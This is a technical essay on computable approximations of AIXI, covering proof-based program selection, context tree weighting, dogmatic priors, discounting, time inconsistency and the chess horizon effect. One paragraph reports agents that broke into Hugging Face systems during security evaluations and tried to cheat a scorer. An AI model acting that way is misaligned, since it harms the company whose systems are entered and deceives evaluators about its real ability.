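This penalty differs from risk aversion. A coin toss that pays 20 or nothing is risky, but its expected value of 10 takes one line to work out, so its gap can be close to zero. AIXItl would prefer it to a certain payment of 9. Policies whose rewards arrive after a long and irregular chain of events are likely to be penalised most, since a program has to follow the whole chain before it can include the reward.

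A program can sometimes establish a high lower bound without running a slow simulation. Hutter points out that some tasks, such as computing the digits of π, have both a short, slow program and a longer, fast one. A proof that the two are equivalent removes the need to run the slow one. In the example, such a shortcut for the slow environment could raise A's provable value to as much as 10.

AIXItl also does not penalise policies for being hard to find, because it tries every program. Hutter discusses an agent that has to read a message encrypted with the product of two large primes. Finding the primes is extremely slow, but checking them takes a single multiplication. He concludes that AIXItl could break the code in theory, but that no practical setup time would be enough.

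The computation test from the previous section classifies the choice of B as a mistake about means. With enough extra time to simulate the slow environment, the claims become 10 and 6, and AIXItl switches to A. But if A's program has no validity proof within *l_P* bits, no increase in *t* will help. More time can even make the choice worse for a while. Suppose A's claim were 5 and B's 4, so that AIXItl chose A. If extra time raised B's claim to 6 and left A's at 5, AIXItl would switch to B, which is worth less.

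In the information test, a truthful message that A is worth 10 doesn't raise the value claimed for A, because no program may rely on an assertion it can't verify. A message containing a short proof could raise it. Hutter allows for programs that check their own bound in each cycle and output 0 when the check fails, and such programs are easy to prove valid.

### Plans that pass from one program to another

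A claim of 7 means that the program will earn at least 7 if it makes every later decision. But it may not make them all, because AIXItl holds a new vote in each cycle.

On a farm with three seasons left, one program digs an irrigation channel for two seasons, earning nothing, and then brings in a harvest worth 10. Another harvests as usual for 2 a season. In the second season, the channel program needs slightly more than time *t*, so the algorithm sets its claim to 0, leaving the channel half-finished and worth nothing.

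| Season | Claim of the channel program | Claim of the harvest program | AIXItl's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | Dig | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Harvest | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Harvest | 2 |

AIXItl earned 4. The harvest program alone would have earned 6, and the channel program alone would have earned 10 with more time. AIXItl did worse than the harvest program would have even though every claim from the two programs was valid and AIXItl's own claim was never below the harvest program's, as the theorem requires. AIXItl also overstated its own value by claiming 7 in the first season. It is time-inconsistent here because it changed its plan without learning anything new about the farm.

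Switching between programs would do no harm if their claims were consistent over time. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, and each program's claim is never higher than the average of its next reward plus its next claim, then AIXItl earns at least what it claims. The proof works backwards from the last cycle, where the acting program's claim is a true lower bound. In each earlier cycle, the vote that follows can only replace the acting program's next claim with a higher one. But validity only requires that claims not be too high, so it doesn't guarantee this consistency.

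Hutter raises the related problem that a program may steer the world into situations only it can handle, as a chess player may reach a position nobody else would know how to play. The other programs then can't make high claims, so a better one may be able to take over only when the game ends. He expects no difficulty when the environment consists of separate episodes, and probably none when the episodes are only loosely linked. On the farm, the trouble arose because the program changed in the middle of an episode.

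### Good programs without proofs

Two more limitations that Hutter lists concern programs that never get to act. Some may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them with a high *w*. Hutter doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, a program could work out good actions without some process of justifying them. But he concedes that this justification might not translate into an estimate of *V^p_ξ* within a reasonable time.

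Modern game-playing systems suggest that this concession matters. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) mentions a neural network that learned from the values a chess engine's search assigned to moves, and now plays strongly without searching. People know such a network is good because they have watched it win, but AIXItl would give it no credit for those wins because they are not a proof about expected reward under ξ.

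Other programs may be valid but lack a validity proof of length *l_P* or less. AIXItl discards these programs during setup, no matter how well they would have acted.

Hutter claims that blind proof search makes AIXItl worse than human thinking "only" in computation time, not in output quality. This is defensible if *l*, *t* and *l_P* can grow as needed, but wrong if they are fixed, as policy A's loss to policy B shows.

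### The limit as the bounds grow

Hutter became more cautious about whether AIXItl approaches AIXI. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), he states flatly that *p\** converges to AIXI's behaviour as *t* and *l* go to infinity. In the 2003 paper, he lets *l_P* grow as well and writes only that "we expect" convergence "in some sense". Letting *l_P* grow was necessary because a fixed *l_P* allows only finitely many proofs, and so only finitely many programs.

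He argues for convergence using programs that approximate AIXI's value from below for *i* steps and then output the best bound and action found so far. These programs are provably valid, and their claims rise towards the optimal value as *i* grows, so the highest claim converges. The chosen action may still keep changing when two actions have exactly equal values.

Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon and iterative values is not limit computable, at least on some universal machines. If AIXItl's action settled on AIXI's after every history as the bounds grew, running AIXItl with ever larger bounds would compute AIXI in the limit. So on those machines, there is at least one history after which AIXItl's action does not settle on AIXI's.

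### Katayama's criticism

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, objects that any limit on program length is a problem in a universe of unknown size, and that the papers on AIXItl do not address how hard it is to calculate exactly with real numbers. His alternative, UCAI, writes its environment models in programming languages in which every program finishes, so it needs no time limit. It also has no length limit. Katayama proves that a computer can calculate the value of each action to any desired precision. The computer can also find the best action with probability 1 if the designer adds small random amounts to the starting weights, which makes exact ties vanishingly unlikely.

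Katayama describes AIXItl as a limit on the environment programs. This description fits the approximation Hutter rejected better than the agent in his theorem, so Katayama's comparison doesn't show that UCAI outperforms the best-vote algorithm. UCAI and AIXItl also alter different parts of AIXI's calculation. UCAI maximises true expected value over a narrower set of worlds without using proofs, and its computation has no practical time bound.

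Katayama also notes that only AIXItl needs non-negative rewards and considers this easy to fix. The obvious fix is to add a constant to every reward, but this is harmless only if the environment is certain to continue. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the agent receives nothing after the environment ends. An ending is then as good as a future in which every reward is 0, the middle of the range. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the range becomes 0 to 2, so an ending is now as bad as the worst possible future, and the agent has a new reason to keep its environment running.

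### Work-bounded agents

AIXItl gives every program the same computing time in every cycle, whether or not the program has a use for it. Sunehag studies agents that must decide how to use limited computing resources. He notes that AIXItl, much like his own definitions, limits both program length and computing time. His agents carry a stored state from one step to the next, which can include programs, data and unfinished calculations. Reading observations, choosing what to compute and deciding what to keep all count as work.

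One of Sunehag's measures, *work-bounded complexity*, is the length of the shortest extra input that lets a system reach a given level of performance within a given amount of work. Suppose a program has to find a particular 20-bit string by testing candidates. Without help, it may need about a million tests. Each revealed bit halves the search, so with ten bits it needs at most 1,024 tests. With a limit of 1,024 tests, the task's work-bounded complexity is therefore 10 bits.

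Stored results can save work in a similar way. An agent may reasonably build a table that earns no reward now, because the table will reduce the computation needed for later decisions. An observer could mistake this for a goal of collecting tables. AIXI would not benefit from such a table, since its definition ignores how much computation a decision takes.

Sunehag also describes a search that resembles the best vote but uses measurement instead of proof. It runs every routine up to a given length on a fixed set of training tasks, checks the answers, and keeps the routine that needs the least total work. The candidates include plain exhaustive search, so the winner can't need more work than that on the training tasks, but it may save no work on other tasks.

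His distinction between *sound* and *complete* tests clarifies what AIXItl's proofs achieve. A test is sound if every output that passes it meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes it. If the goal is a program worth at least 5 when left in control, then requiring a valid claim of 5 is a sound test. It is not complete, because policy A meets the goal but fails the test. Sunehag proves that passing a sound test takes at least as much work as meeting the goal, and for AIXItl the extra work is certification.

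Unsound tests shift behaviour in a different direction. A program can easily pass a finite list of test questions by storing the right answers, yet fail on everything else. Sunehag relates this to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during security evaluations. According to the investigators' report he cites, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat the scorer had usually received an impossible task by accident, so they could pass the test but not do the task.

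## Agents that can consider only some possible worlds

A designer can shrink 𝓜, the set of environments that the agent considers possible, instead of limiting the policies as AIXItl does. Hutter rejected this approach because planning required too much computation. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) reduced that computation by sampling possible futures and built an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation.

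### Context tree weighting

Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, encodes its history as a string of bits and predicts each bit of the next percept from roughly the last *D* bits. Each candidate model is a *prediction suffix tree*, a set of rules such as "if the last bit was 1, the next is 1 with probability 0.1; if it was 0, look at the bit before". The agent learns the probabilities by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed some context, it estimates the probability of a one as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so one zero and three ones give 3.5/5 = 0.7.

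*Context tree weighting* averages the predictions of every tree up to depth *D*. Larger trees start with less weight, much as longer programs do in AIXI. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and each extra bit of depth roughly squares the number. The method never lists them. It keeps one pair of counts per context and combines them with the rule

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

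where *P_n* is the probability that the trees jointly give to the bits seen after context *n*. The first term covers trees that look no further back than *n*, and the second covers trees that also distinguish the bit before it. A new bit affects only one path through the contexts, so an update takes time proportional to *D*.

How well any such mixture predicts depends on its best member. Veness and colleagues adapt a theorem of Hutter's to show that, over *n* steps in a true environment μ,

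$$\text{total expected squared error}\;\le\;\min_{\rho\in\mathcal M}\big\{-\ln w_\rho+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\big\}$$

Here *w_ρ* is a model's starting weight and *D_n* measures how far its predictions diverge from the truth. If some tree within the depth limit describes the environment, *D_n* grows only logarithmically and the average error goes to zero. If no such tree does, *D_n* can grow in proportion to *n*, in which case the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

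### The 2011 experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems whose rules it had to learn. The table gives the scores. The memory column shows *D* divided by the number of bits each step takes up.

| Problem | Memory (steps, approx.) | Steps of experience for near-optimal play | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze, nothing visible | 11 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
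| Cheese maze, only adjacent walls visible | 9 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger: listen, then pick a door | 9 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger: sit to listen, stand to open | 7 | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid, nothing visible | 24 | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2.5 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 5 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

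The agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms wherever the researchers could compare them. Its short memory did not hurt its play in tic-tac-toe, because the board shows everything that matters. In the blind grid, where the right move depends on which moves have already failed, it could look back 24 steps.

Veness and colleagues also tried a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent, which remembered fewer than four steps, learned to avoid walls, seek food and flee ghosts, but it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. This could be because of its short memory or because its search looked only four steps ahead. They also note that the agent had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. But their list of rewards includes nothing for catching a ghost, so this may not be a failure by the stated objective.

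These results are old, and the problems were small even at the time. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### A harvest the agent cannot trace to its planting

Suppose a farming agent remembers only the last three months but plans over a ten-month season. It always sees which month it is. In month 1 it can either plant, which lowers its utility by 1, or rest. After that it can only wait. The field looks the same whether or not it planted until month 10, when its utility rises by 5 if it planted. The ideal maximiser plants every season, for a net gain of 4 each time.

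The limited agent starts with 100 exploratory seasons and plants in half of them. In month 10 it remembers only months 7 to 9, which are the same in every season, so every model in its class predicts the harvest from its overall frequency of one half. The agent therefore expects a harvest worth 2.5 whatever it does in month 1. Planting looks worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and resting looks worth 2.5, so it rests. After another 300 seasons of rest, the estimated chance of a harvest has fallen to 50.5/401, or about 0.13. Planting now looks worth −0.37 and resting 0.63. Because the agent always expects the same harvest from both actions, its choice depends only on the cost of planting.

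The agent would also ignore delayed damage, taking 1 now even if it lost 5 in month 10 as a result. Its predictions still keep improving. It never plants, so no harvest comes, and it increasingly expects none. The problem therefore doesn't show up in its prediction errors.

A longer memory would help the agent, but more search would not, because it already plans to the end of the season. With a nine-month memory, it could learn from the same 100 exploratory seasons that harvests follow planting. A visible sprout would also help. The agent could then learn that planting leads to a sprout, that a sprout this month means a sprout next month, and that a sprout in month 9 means a harvest. Each of these links needs only a month or so of memory. This is a good reason to call the agent's behaviour a mistake about means, because an agent that did not value the harvest would still rest even if it could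 see the sprouts.

### Priors that keep an agent from trying alternatives

An agent can neglect a rewarding option even when the class of worlds it considers contains every computable world. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for exact AIXI. AIXI's starting weights on possible worlds, or *prior*, depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and some languages give priors that lead it to neglect such an option.

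Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, with rewards between 0 and 1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after its first deviation. Then mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. As long as the agent follows π, the two parts predict the same percepts, so experience doesn't change their relative weights. With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment keeps a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so deviating is worth at most about 0.09. If π is "stay at home" and the agent expects 0.2 from it, the agent stays at home, even if going out would really earn 0.9. It goes out only once it expects about 0.1 or less from staying at home.

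A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling one lever of a slot machine forever, as long as that lever gives some reward. It can also make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. An agent that considers only the next reward avoids this prediction failure, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for agents with a finite lifetime. For each world, the prior includes equally weighted copies that swap the meanings of the actions in every possible pattern over the agent's life. The agent then expects the same reward from every policy, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This prior needs a language whose shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime in steps, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural.

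Changing the language does little harm to pure prediction, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecast and can correct its mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns the true value of its own policy, but it may never learn how much reward other policies would have earned.

Requiring short translations to and from some reference language only moves the problem of excluding bad languages to the choice of reference. It also doesn't clearly exclude dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.1, programs in the reference language need at most 4 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. The translation in the other direction gets longer mainly with the complexity of the policy π, which is small for "do nothing".

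Leike and Hutter's result extends to Bayesian agents with smaller classes of environments that react to actions, if the designer can set the weights freely. Excluding a world from the class sets its weight to zero, and no experience can raise it. So a designer who picks a convenient class has to check whether it contains the worlds in which an untried action would turn out well, and how much weight remains on worlds in which that action would be disastrous.

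An important exception is a class in which every world is a Markov decision process with a fully visible state and lets the agent recover from any mistake. In such a class, the agent's value approaches the optimum if it looks ever further ahead. Veness and colleagues use a similar result to argue that their agent can approach the best long-run average reward, though they admit that the argument is not fully rigorous. But an agent restricted to such worlds treats every mistake as recoverable, which is dangerous if some mistakes in the real world are not.

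The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it maximised expected reward under its beliefs. MC-AIXI-CTW acted at random with a probability that started between 0.9 and 0.9999 and then decayed. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average shortfall from the optimum goes to zero whichever language one uses. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Such exploration departs further from maximising expected reward, to correct for beliefs that the designer doesn't trust.

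### Probability that goes missing

AIXI's full class also includes programs that stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance and remove them. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares several ways the agent can treat the missing probability.

The missing probability may be the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, after which the agent receives no reward. It may instead reflect ignorance, because something will happen next but the stalled programs give no indication of what. Under this second interpretation, the paper uses a *Choquet integral*, which here amounts to assuming the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. A third option is to treat the gap as a defect and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

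In the paper's example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of ½ that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The weight on rewards starts at ½ and halves at every step, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The first row below is from the paper, and the others follow from the same numbers.

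| Treatment of missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death: no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance: worst continuation, 1 at every step | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Rescaling: the stop never happens | 1 | 2 | Risky |

If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, even though this environment never gives it, the worst continuation becomes a reward of 0 at every step, and the agent that assumes the worst switches to the safe action. If the designer instead subtracts 3 from both rewards and allows only those two values, the choices in the second and third rows stay the same, but the choice in the first row reverses. Always playing safe is now worth −2 and always taking the risk −1/3, because an ending now stops the negative rewards. The paper cites earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter on such suicidal behaviour in agents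 whose rewards are negative.

The paper finds no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and it acknowledges that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Assuming the worst does have a technical advantage. For suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate the resulting value from below. This is not always possible when missing probability is interpreted as death and rewards can be negative.

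Designers who run candidate models under a time limit face the same choice, because a model that has not finished leaves its share of the probability unassigned. If they drop that share and rescale the rest, the agent plans only for worlds that are quick to simulate. If they count it as zero reward, the agent avoids actions whose consequences are slow to compute. Context trees avoid the problem because their probabilities always add up to 1. But for the same reason, MC-AIXI-CTW can't represent an interaction that ends, so it always expects another percept.

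### Predicting returns instead of worlds

An agent can also do without a model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts its own *return*, the discounted reward over the next *H* steps, after each possible action. It averages over a class of return-predictors, as AIXI averages over environments. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Since the return for an action is known only *H* steps later, the agent learns from returns recorded at intervals of at least *H*.

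Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best value then available. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for every computable environment if the margin is below ¼. However, both values are measured from the agent's current situation, so a random step into an inescapable trap does not count against the agent afterwards.

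The proof still restricts what the world can be like, because it requires a *grain of truth*, which means that the class of predictors must contain the correct one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that Bayesian predictions then converge even if the future does not resemble the past. The condition is circular for AIQI because the true returns depend on the agent's policy, which depends on the class of predictors. Kim and Lee show that one can satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

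A class of return-predictors can nevertheless exclude different possibilities than a class of environments does. Suppose the farming agent's return-predictors use only the last three months and the current action, and *H* is ten months. In month 1 the agent compares the returns that followed planting with those that followed resting. Ignoring discounting, these are 4 for planting and 0 for resting, so it plants. It doesn't need to remember the planting until the harvest, because it predicts the whole season's return when it chooses. If *H* were below ten months, the return wouldn't include the harvest and the agent would rest.

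## Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

AIQI predicts only *H* steps ahead, and most planners that have to act on time also have a cut-off. Designers can set the cut-off at a fixed date or let it move with the agent. A robot with a fixed end date of step 10 considers steps 1 to 10 when it starts, steps 2 to 10 after one move, and only step 10 at the end. A robot with a moving horizon of ten steps considers steps 1 to 10, then 2 to 11, then 3 to 12. Both ignore everything after the cut-off, but the robot with the moving horizon also maximises a slightly different quantity after every move, because each move adds a step that it had previously ignored.

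### An agent that never stops waiting

In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show how badly an agent with a moving horizon can do. At each step, their agent can stop or wait. Stopping at step *t* gives a reward of *t*/(*t* + 1), so the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. Waiting gives no reward, and the agent gets nothing more after it stops.

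Suppose the agent always counts only rewards from the current step and the next, and weights them equally. At step 1, stopping gives a reward of 1/2, while waiting once and then stopping gives 2/3, so the agent waits. It planned to stop at step 2, but once there it also considers step 3, where stopping gives 3/4, so it waits again. It keeps waiting at every later step for the same reason and never receives a reward.

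An agent with no cut-off and a discount factor of 0.9 does much better. The table shows how much the agent values each stopping time at each of the first three steps.

| Stop at step | Payment | Worth at step 1 | Worth at step 2 | Worth at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.9 × 0.667 = 0.600 | 0.667 | – |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.81 × 0.750 = 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
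| 4 | 0.800 | 0.729 × 0.800 = 0.583 | 0.648 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.656 × 0.833 = 0.547 | 0.608 | 0.675 |

At step 1 the agent plans to stop at step 3. It makes the same plan at step 2, and at step 3 it stops and collects 3/4.

More lookahead doesn't help the first agent. With a moving horizon of a thousand steps, it would always plan to stop 999 steps later and would still earn nothing. The computation test therefore gives an odd result, because no finite amount of extra search changes the agent's choice, yet its behaviour is a poor guide to what it values. The agent maximises a two-step objective afresh at each step, and this predicts every choice it makes. But it waits forever and never obtains any of the reward it is maximising, which is the worst possible outcome by that objective.

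Removing the horizon altogether and leaving rewards undiscounted would not help either. Every stopping time would then be worse than some later one, so no best policy would exist. Hutter gives a related example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for *s* days in a row can then take *s*² days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would give it only 72 days of holiday. The longer the agent lives, the later it should stop working, and in the limit of an infinite life it works forever and gets no reward.

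### Which weightings keep an agent to its plan

Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which ways of weighting time avoid such reversals. Write *d^k_t* for the weight that the agent, at step *k*, gives to a reward at date *t*. They call a weighting time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by the weights of one step are also best by the weights of any other. Their theorem says that this holds exactly when, for each *k*, there is a positive number α_k such that

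$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for every date }t\ge k$$

In words, the agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down together as it ages, but it may not change their proportions.

One half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the table above, for instance, each column is the previous one divided by 0.9.

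For the other half, suppose the proportions do change. Then the relative weight of some two dates differs between step 1 and a later step *k*, and we can construct a choice between rewards on those dates that the agent will reverse. One example uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which Evans and colleagues used to model temptation and which weights a reward *n* steps away by 1/(1 + κ*n*). Set κ = 1, and suppose the agent can have either a reward of 0.65 in three years or a reward of 1 in four years. Today the weights are 1/4 and 1/5, so the options are worth 0.1625 and 0.2, and the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. Three years later the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the options are worth 0.65 and 0.5, and it takes the smaller one. The choice reverses because 0.65 lies between the ratios of the later date's weight to the earlier date's, which are 0.8 today and 0.5 three years later. Lattimore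 and Hutter mention that many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks.

The theorem also explains why geometric discounting is special. Suppose the weight depends only on the delay, so that a reward *n* steps away always has weight *w*(*n*). Seen from step 1, dates 2 and 3 are one and two steps away. Seen from step 2, they are zero and one step away. Consistency requires the same proportion in both cases:

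$$\frac{w(2)}{w(1)}=\frac{w(1)}{w(0)}$$

The same argument for dates 3 and 4 gives *w*(3)/*w*(2) = *w*(2)/*w*(1), and so on. Each weight is therefore the previous one times a constant γ, which makes *w*(*n*) proportional to γ^*n*. Strotz (1955) proved this for continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*.

A designer has more choice when the weights depend on the calendar date. The designer can choose any fixed weights, and the agent will keep to its plans as long as it never re-centres them on the present. A fixed end date, for example, gives every date up to the end a weight of 1 and every later date a weight of 0. A moving horizon of two steps re-centres the weights at each step, so date 3 has a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2.

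### How much an inconsistent agent can lose

If the weights are only slightly inconsistent, the damage is small. Lattimore and Hutter measure it as the difference, by the weights the agent has at step 1, between the best policy and the policy π that it follows when it replans at every step. They prove that

$$V^*_{d^1}-V^{\pi}_{d^1}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\;\sum_{i>k}\big|d^k_i-d^{k+1}_i\big|$$

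where *t* is the first date from which no policy can expect more than ε. The inner sum measures how much the weights on future dates shift between one step and the next. Rounding errors in a discount factor make this sum tiny, so they cannot cause endless delay. The bound is also tight, since for any *t* Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the agent loses almost as much as the formula allows.

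The theorem is useful in practice for planners that apply a consistent weighting but stop after *N* steps. Each move then adds one new date, whose weight is small if *N* is large. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights beyond the fiftieth step add up to about 0.05. By the theorem, the agent loses at most that much measured by its truncated weights, and so at most about 0.1 measured by the full weights, out of a possible total of 10.

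This is a worst case, and a planner can do much better. In the stopping problem, an agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 but looks only two steps ahead compares the value of stopping now with the discounted value of waiting. It compares 0.5 with 0.6 at step 1, 0.667 with 0.675 at step 2, and 0.75 with 0.72 at step 3, where it stops, as the agent without a cut-off does. The discount factor prevents the endless delay, although designers often choose it for other reasons.

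Lattimore and Hutter note that game programs commonly search to a fixed depth, yet inconsistency seldom seems to cause them serious problems. They presume that few games have rewards arranged like those in the stopping problem. Inconsistency may seldom cause serious problems for good modern programs, but early chess programs often harmed their own play by abandoning their plans.

### The horizon effect

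Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this failure the *horizon effect*. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there, mostly by counting pieces. A loss that comes after that depth does not affect the score. The program can therefore improve its score by delaying an inevitable loss until after the cut-off, even if the delaying moves weaken its position.

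Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, works through a position in which a black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat only to b3, where Black traps it by advancing another pawn to c4. White will lose it whatever happens. The program searches three plies (a *ply* is a move by one side) and after that examines only captures:

1. It tries the retreat to b3. Black advances the pawn, White makes some other move, and the search through captures finds that Black takes the bishop.
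2. It tries pushing a pawn to e5 first. Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop to b3. The three plies are now used up. Black's trapping move is not a capture, so the program doesn't consider it, and the bishop looks safe at the price of a pawn.
3. It pushes the pawn, Black takes it, and the threat to the bishop is still there. The program now gives up a rook for a bishop, which again uses up enough plies to hide the trap.

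Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a bishop as 3 and a rook as 5. By that count, White has now given up three points to save a three-point bishop, which Black can still trap. Berliner had seen programs give up material like this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Cut-offs can also make a program too hasty. In another of Berliner's positions, White can push a pawn that is about to become a queen, which forces Black to give up a knight for it. Two quiet bishop moves would have prepared the advance so that Black could not make this trade. But this larger gain lies beyond the program's three-ply search, so the program takes the smaller one. The cut-off therefore leads the program both to make sacrifices that only postpone losses and to take smaller gains too early.

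*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, describes how people could exploit this. In one position, Black could win easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs of the time instead gave up four pawns, one after another, to delay the capture, which left the game drawn. In another position, White's best chance against a popular chess computer was to leave a trapped knight on the board. While the knight could still be captured, the computer kept sacrificing pawns to delay this, and gave away the win. A modern program solves the rook position in a second or two.

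Some programs searched two plies further along their preferred line to check that its advantage lasted. Berliner objected that this catches only threats that take one move to carry out, and that merely shifting the horizon cannot solve the problem. A deeper search reveals a loss just beyond the old cut-off, but the program can then look for moves that delay the loss past the new one.

A better repair is *quiescence search*, which continues the search from unsettled positions until nothing drastic is about to happen. Its success depends on what counts as unsettled. The program in Berliner's example already had a quiescence search, but it followed only captures and so missed the quiet pawn move that trapped the bishop. Berliner proposed using the same rules in the quiescence search as in the main search, or keeping a description of each threat found earlier and checking at the end whether the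 threat was still there.

### The 2017 discounting experiments

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested several weightings of future rewards on AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows its environment, so false beliefs could not cause any odd behaviour. The agent planned by sampling possible futures ten steps ahead, or seven for one of the weightings.

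At every step the agent could either take a reward of 4 or move along a chain that gave no reward until the sixth move in a row, which gave 1,000. Taking the 4 sent the agent back to the start of the chain. Each run lasted 200 steps.

| Weighting | Setting | Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ of 0.4 or less | Always takes the 4 | 792 |
| Geometric | γ of 0.6 or more | Always follows the chain | 33,000 |
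| Hyperbolic | κ below 1.8 | Always follows the chain | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ of 1.8 | Always plans to take the 4 once more and then follow the chain | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ above 1.8 | Always takes the 4 | 792 |
| Power (weight *t*^−1.01 on date *t*) | One setting only | Takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then mixes, then follows the chain | 15,412 |

With γ = 0.5, the agent switched erratically between the two courses. Only the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 broke its own plans, and it did so at all 200 steps. For the κ inequalities, the table follows Lamont and colleagues' published abstract. The longer version of the paper reverses these inequalities, but the abstract's version fits the formula, since a larger κ discounts the future more steeply.

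Lamont and colleagues conclude that, given suitable search settings, the agent behaved as theory predicts. It showed the predicted kinds of behaviour, but an exact maximiser would not show them with the numbers used. With κ = 1.8, starting the chain at once gives a reward of 1,000 five steps away, which is worth 1,000/10 = 100. Taking the 4 first and then starting the chain is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8, or about 89, so an exact maximiser would start at once. It would procrastinate if κ were 10, when starting at once is worth 19.6 and starting one step later 20.4. Under power weights, the chain is worth about 164 at the first step and seven rewards of 4 only about 10, so an exact maximiser would not spend 100 steps on the small reward either. The sampled search may have undervalued the chain, or the code may have weighted rewards differently from the published formula. In either case, the experiment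 is weaker evidence about discounting than it appears, and some of the short-sightedness probably came from how the agent planned.

### Comparing the remedies

The stopping problem gives a rough comparison of ways to handle a cut-off. Rewards in the table are undiscounted unless the table gives a weighting.

| Planner | Stops at step | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead, replans every step | Never | 0 |
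| Looks two steps ahead, finishes each plan before replanning | 2 | 2/3 |
| Looks two steps ahead, foresees its own later choices | 1 or 2 | 1/2 or 2/3 |
| Counts everything up to step 10 | 10 | 10/11 |
| Looks ahead to twice its present age | Never | 0 |
| Power weights *t*^−1.01 | 1 | 1/2 |

A fixed lifetime does best here, but designers often don't know how long an agent will run. Hutter points out that the running time may depend on how good the agent's outputs are. A distant end date also leaves the agent with the long search that the cut-off was supposed to avoid, and as the date approaches, the agent stops taking into account damage that comes after it.

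A horizon that grows with the agent's age removes the need to pick a date. Hutter finds this fairly natural, since people of age *k* seldom plan for more than about the next *k* years. But a growing horizon isn't enough to make an agent consistent. An agent that looks ahead to twice its age still sees a better payment ahead at every step, so it never takes one. Power weights make the agent consistent because each weight is tied to a fixed date, and they still make it more patient as it gets older. An agent that meets the stopping problem at step 1 takes 1/2 immediately, while one that first meets it at step 100 waits nine steps and takes 10/11. The drawback is that the agent has little patience when young.

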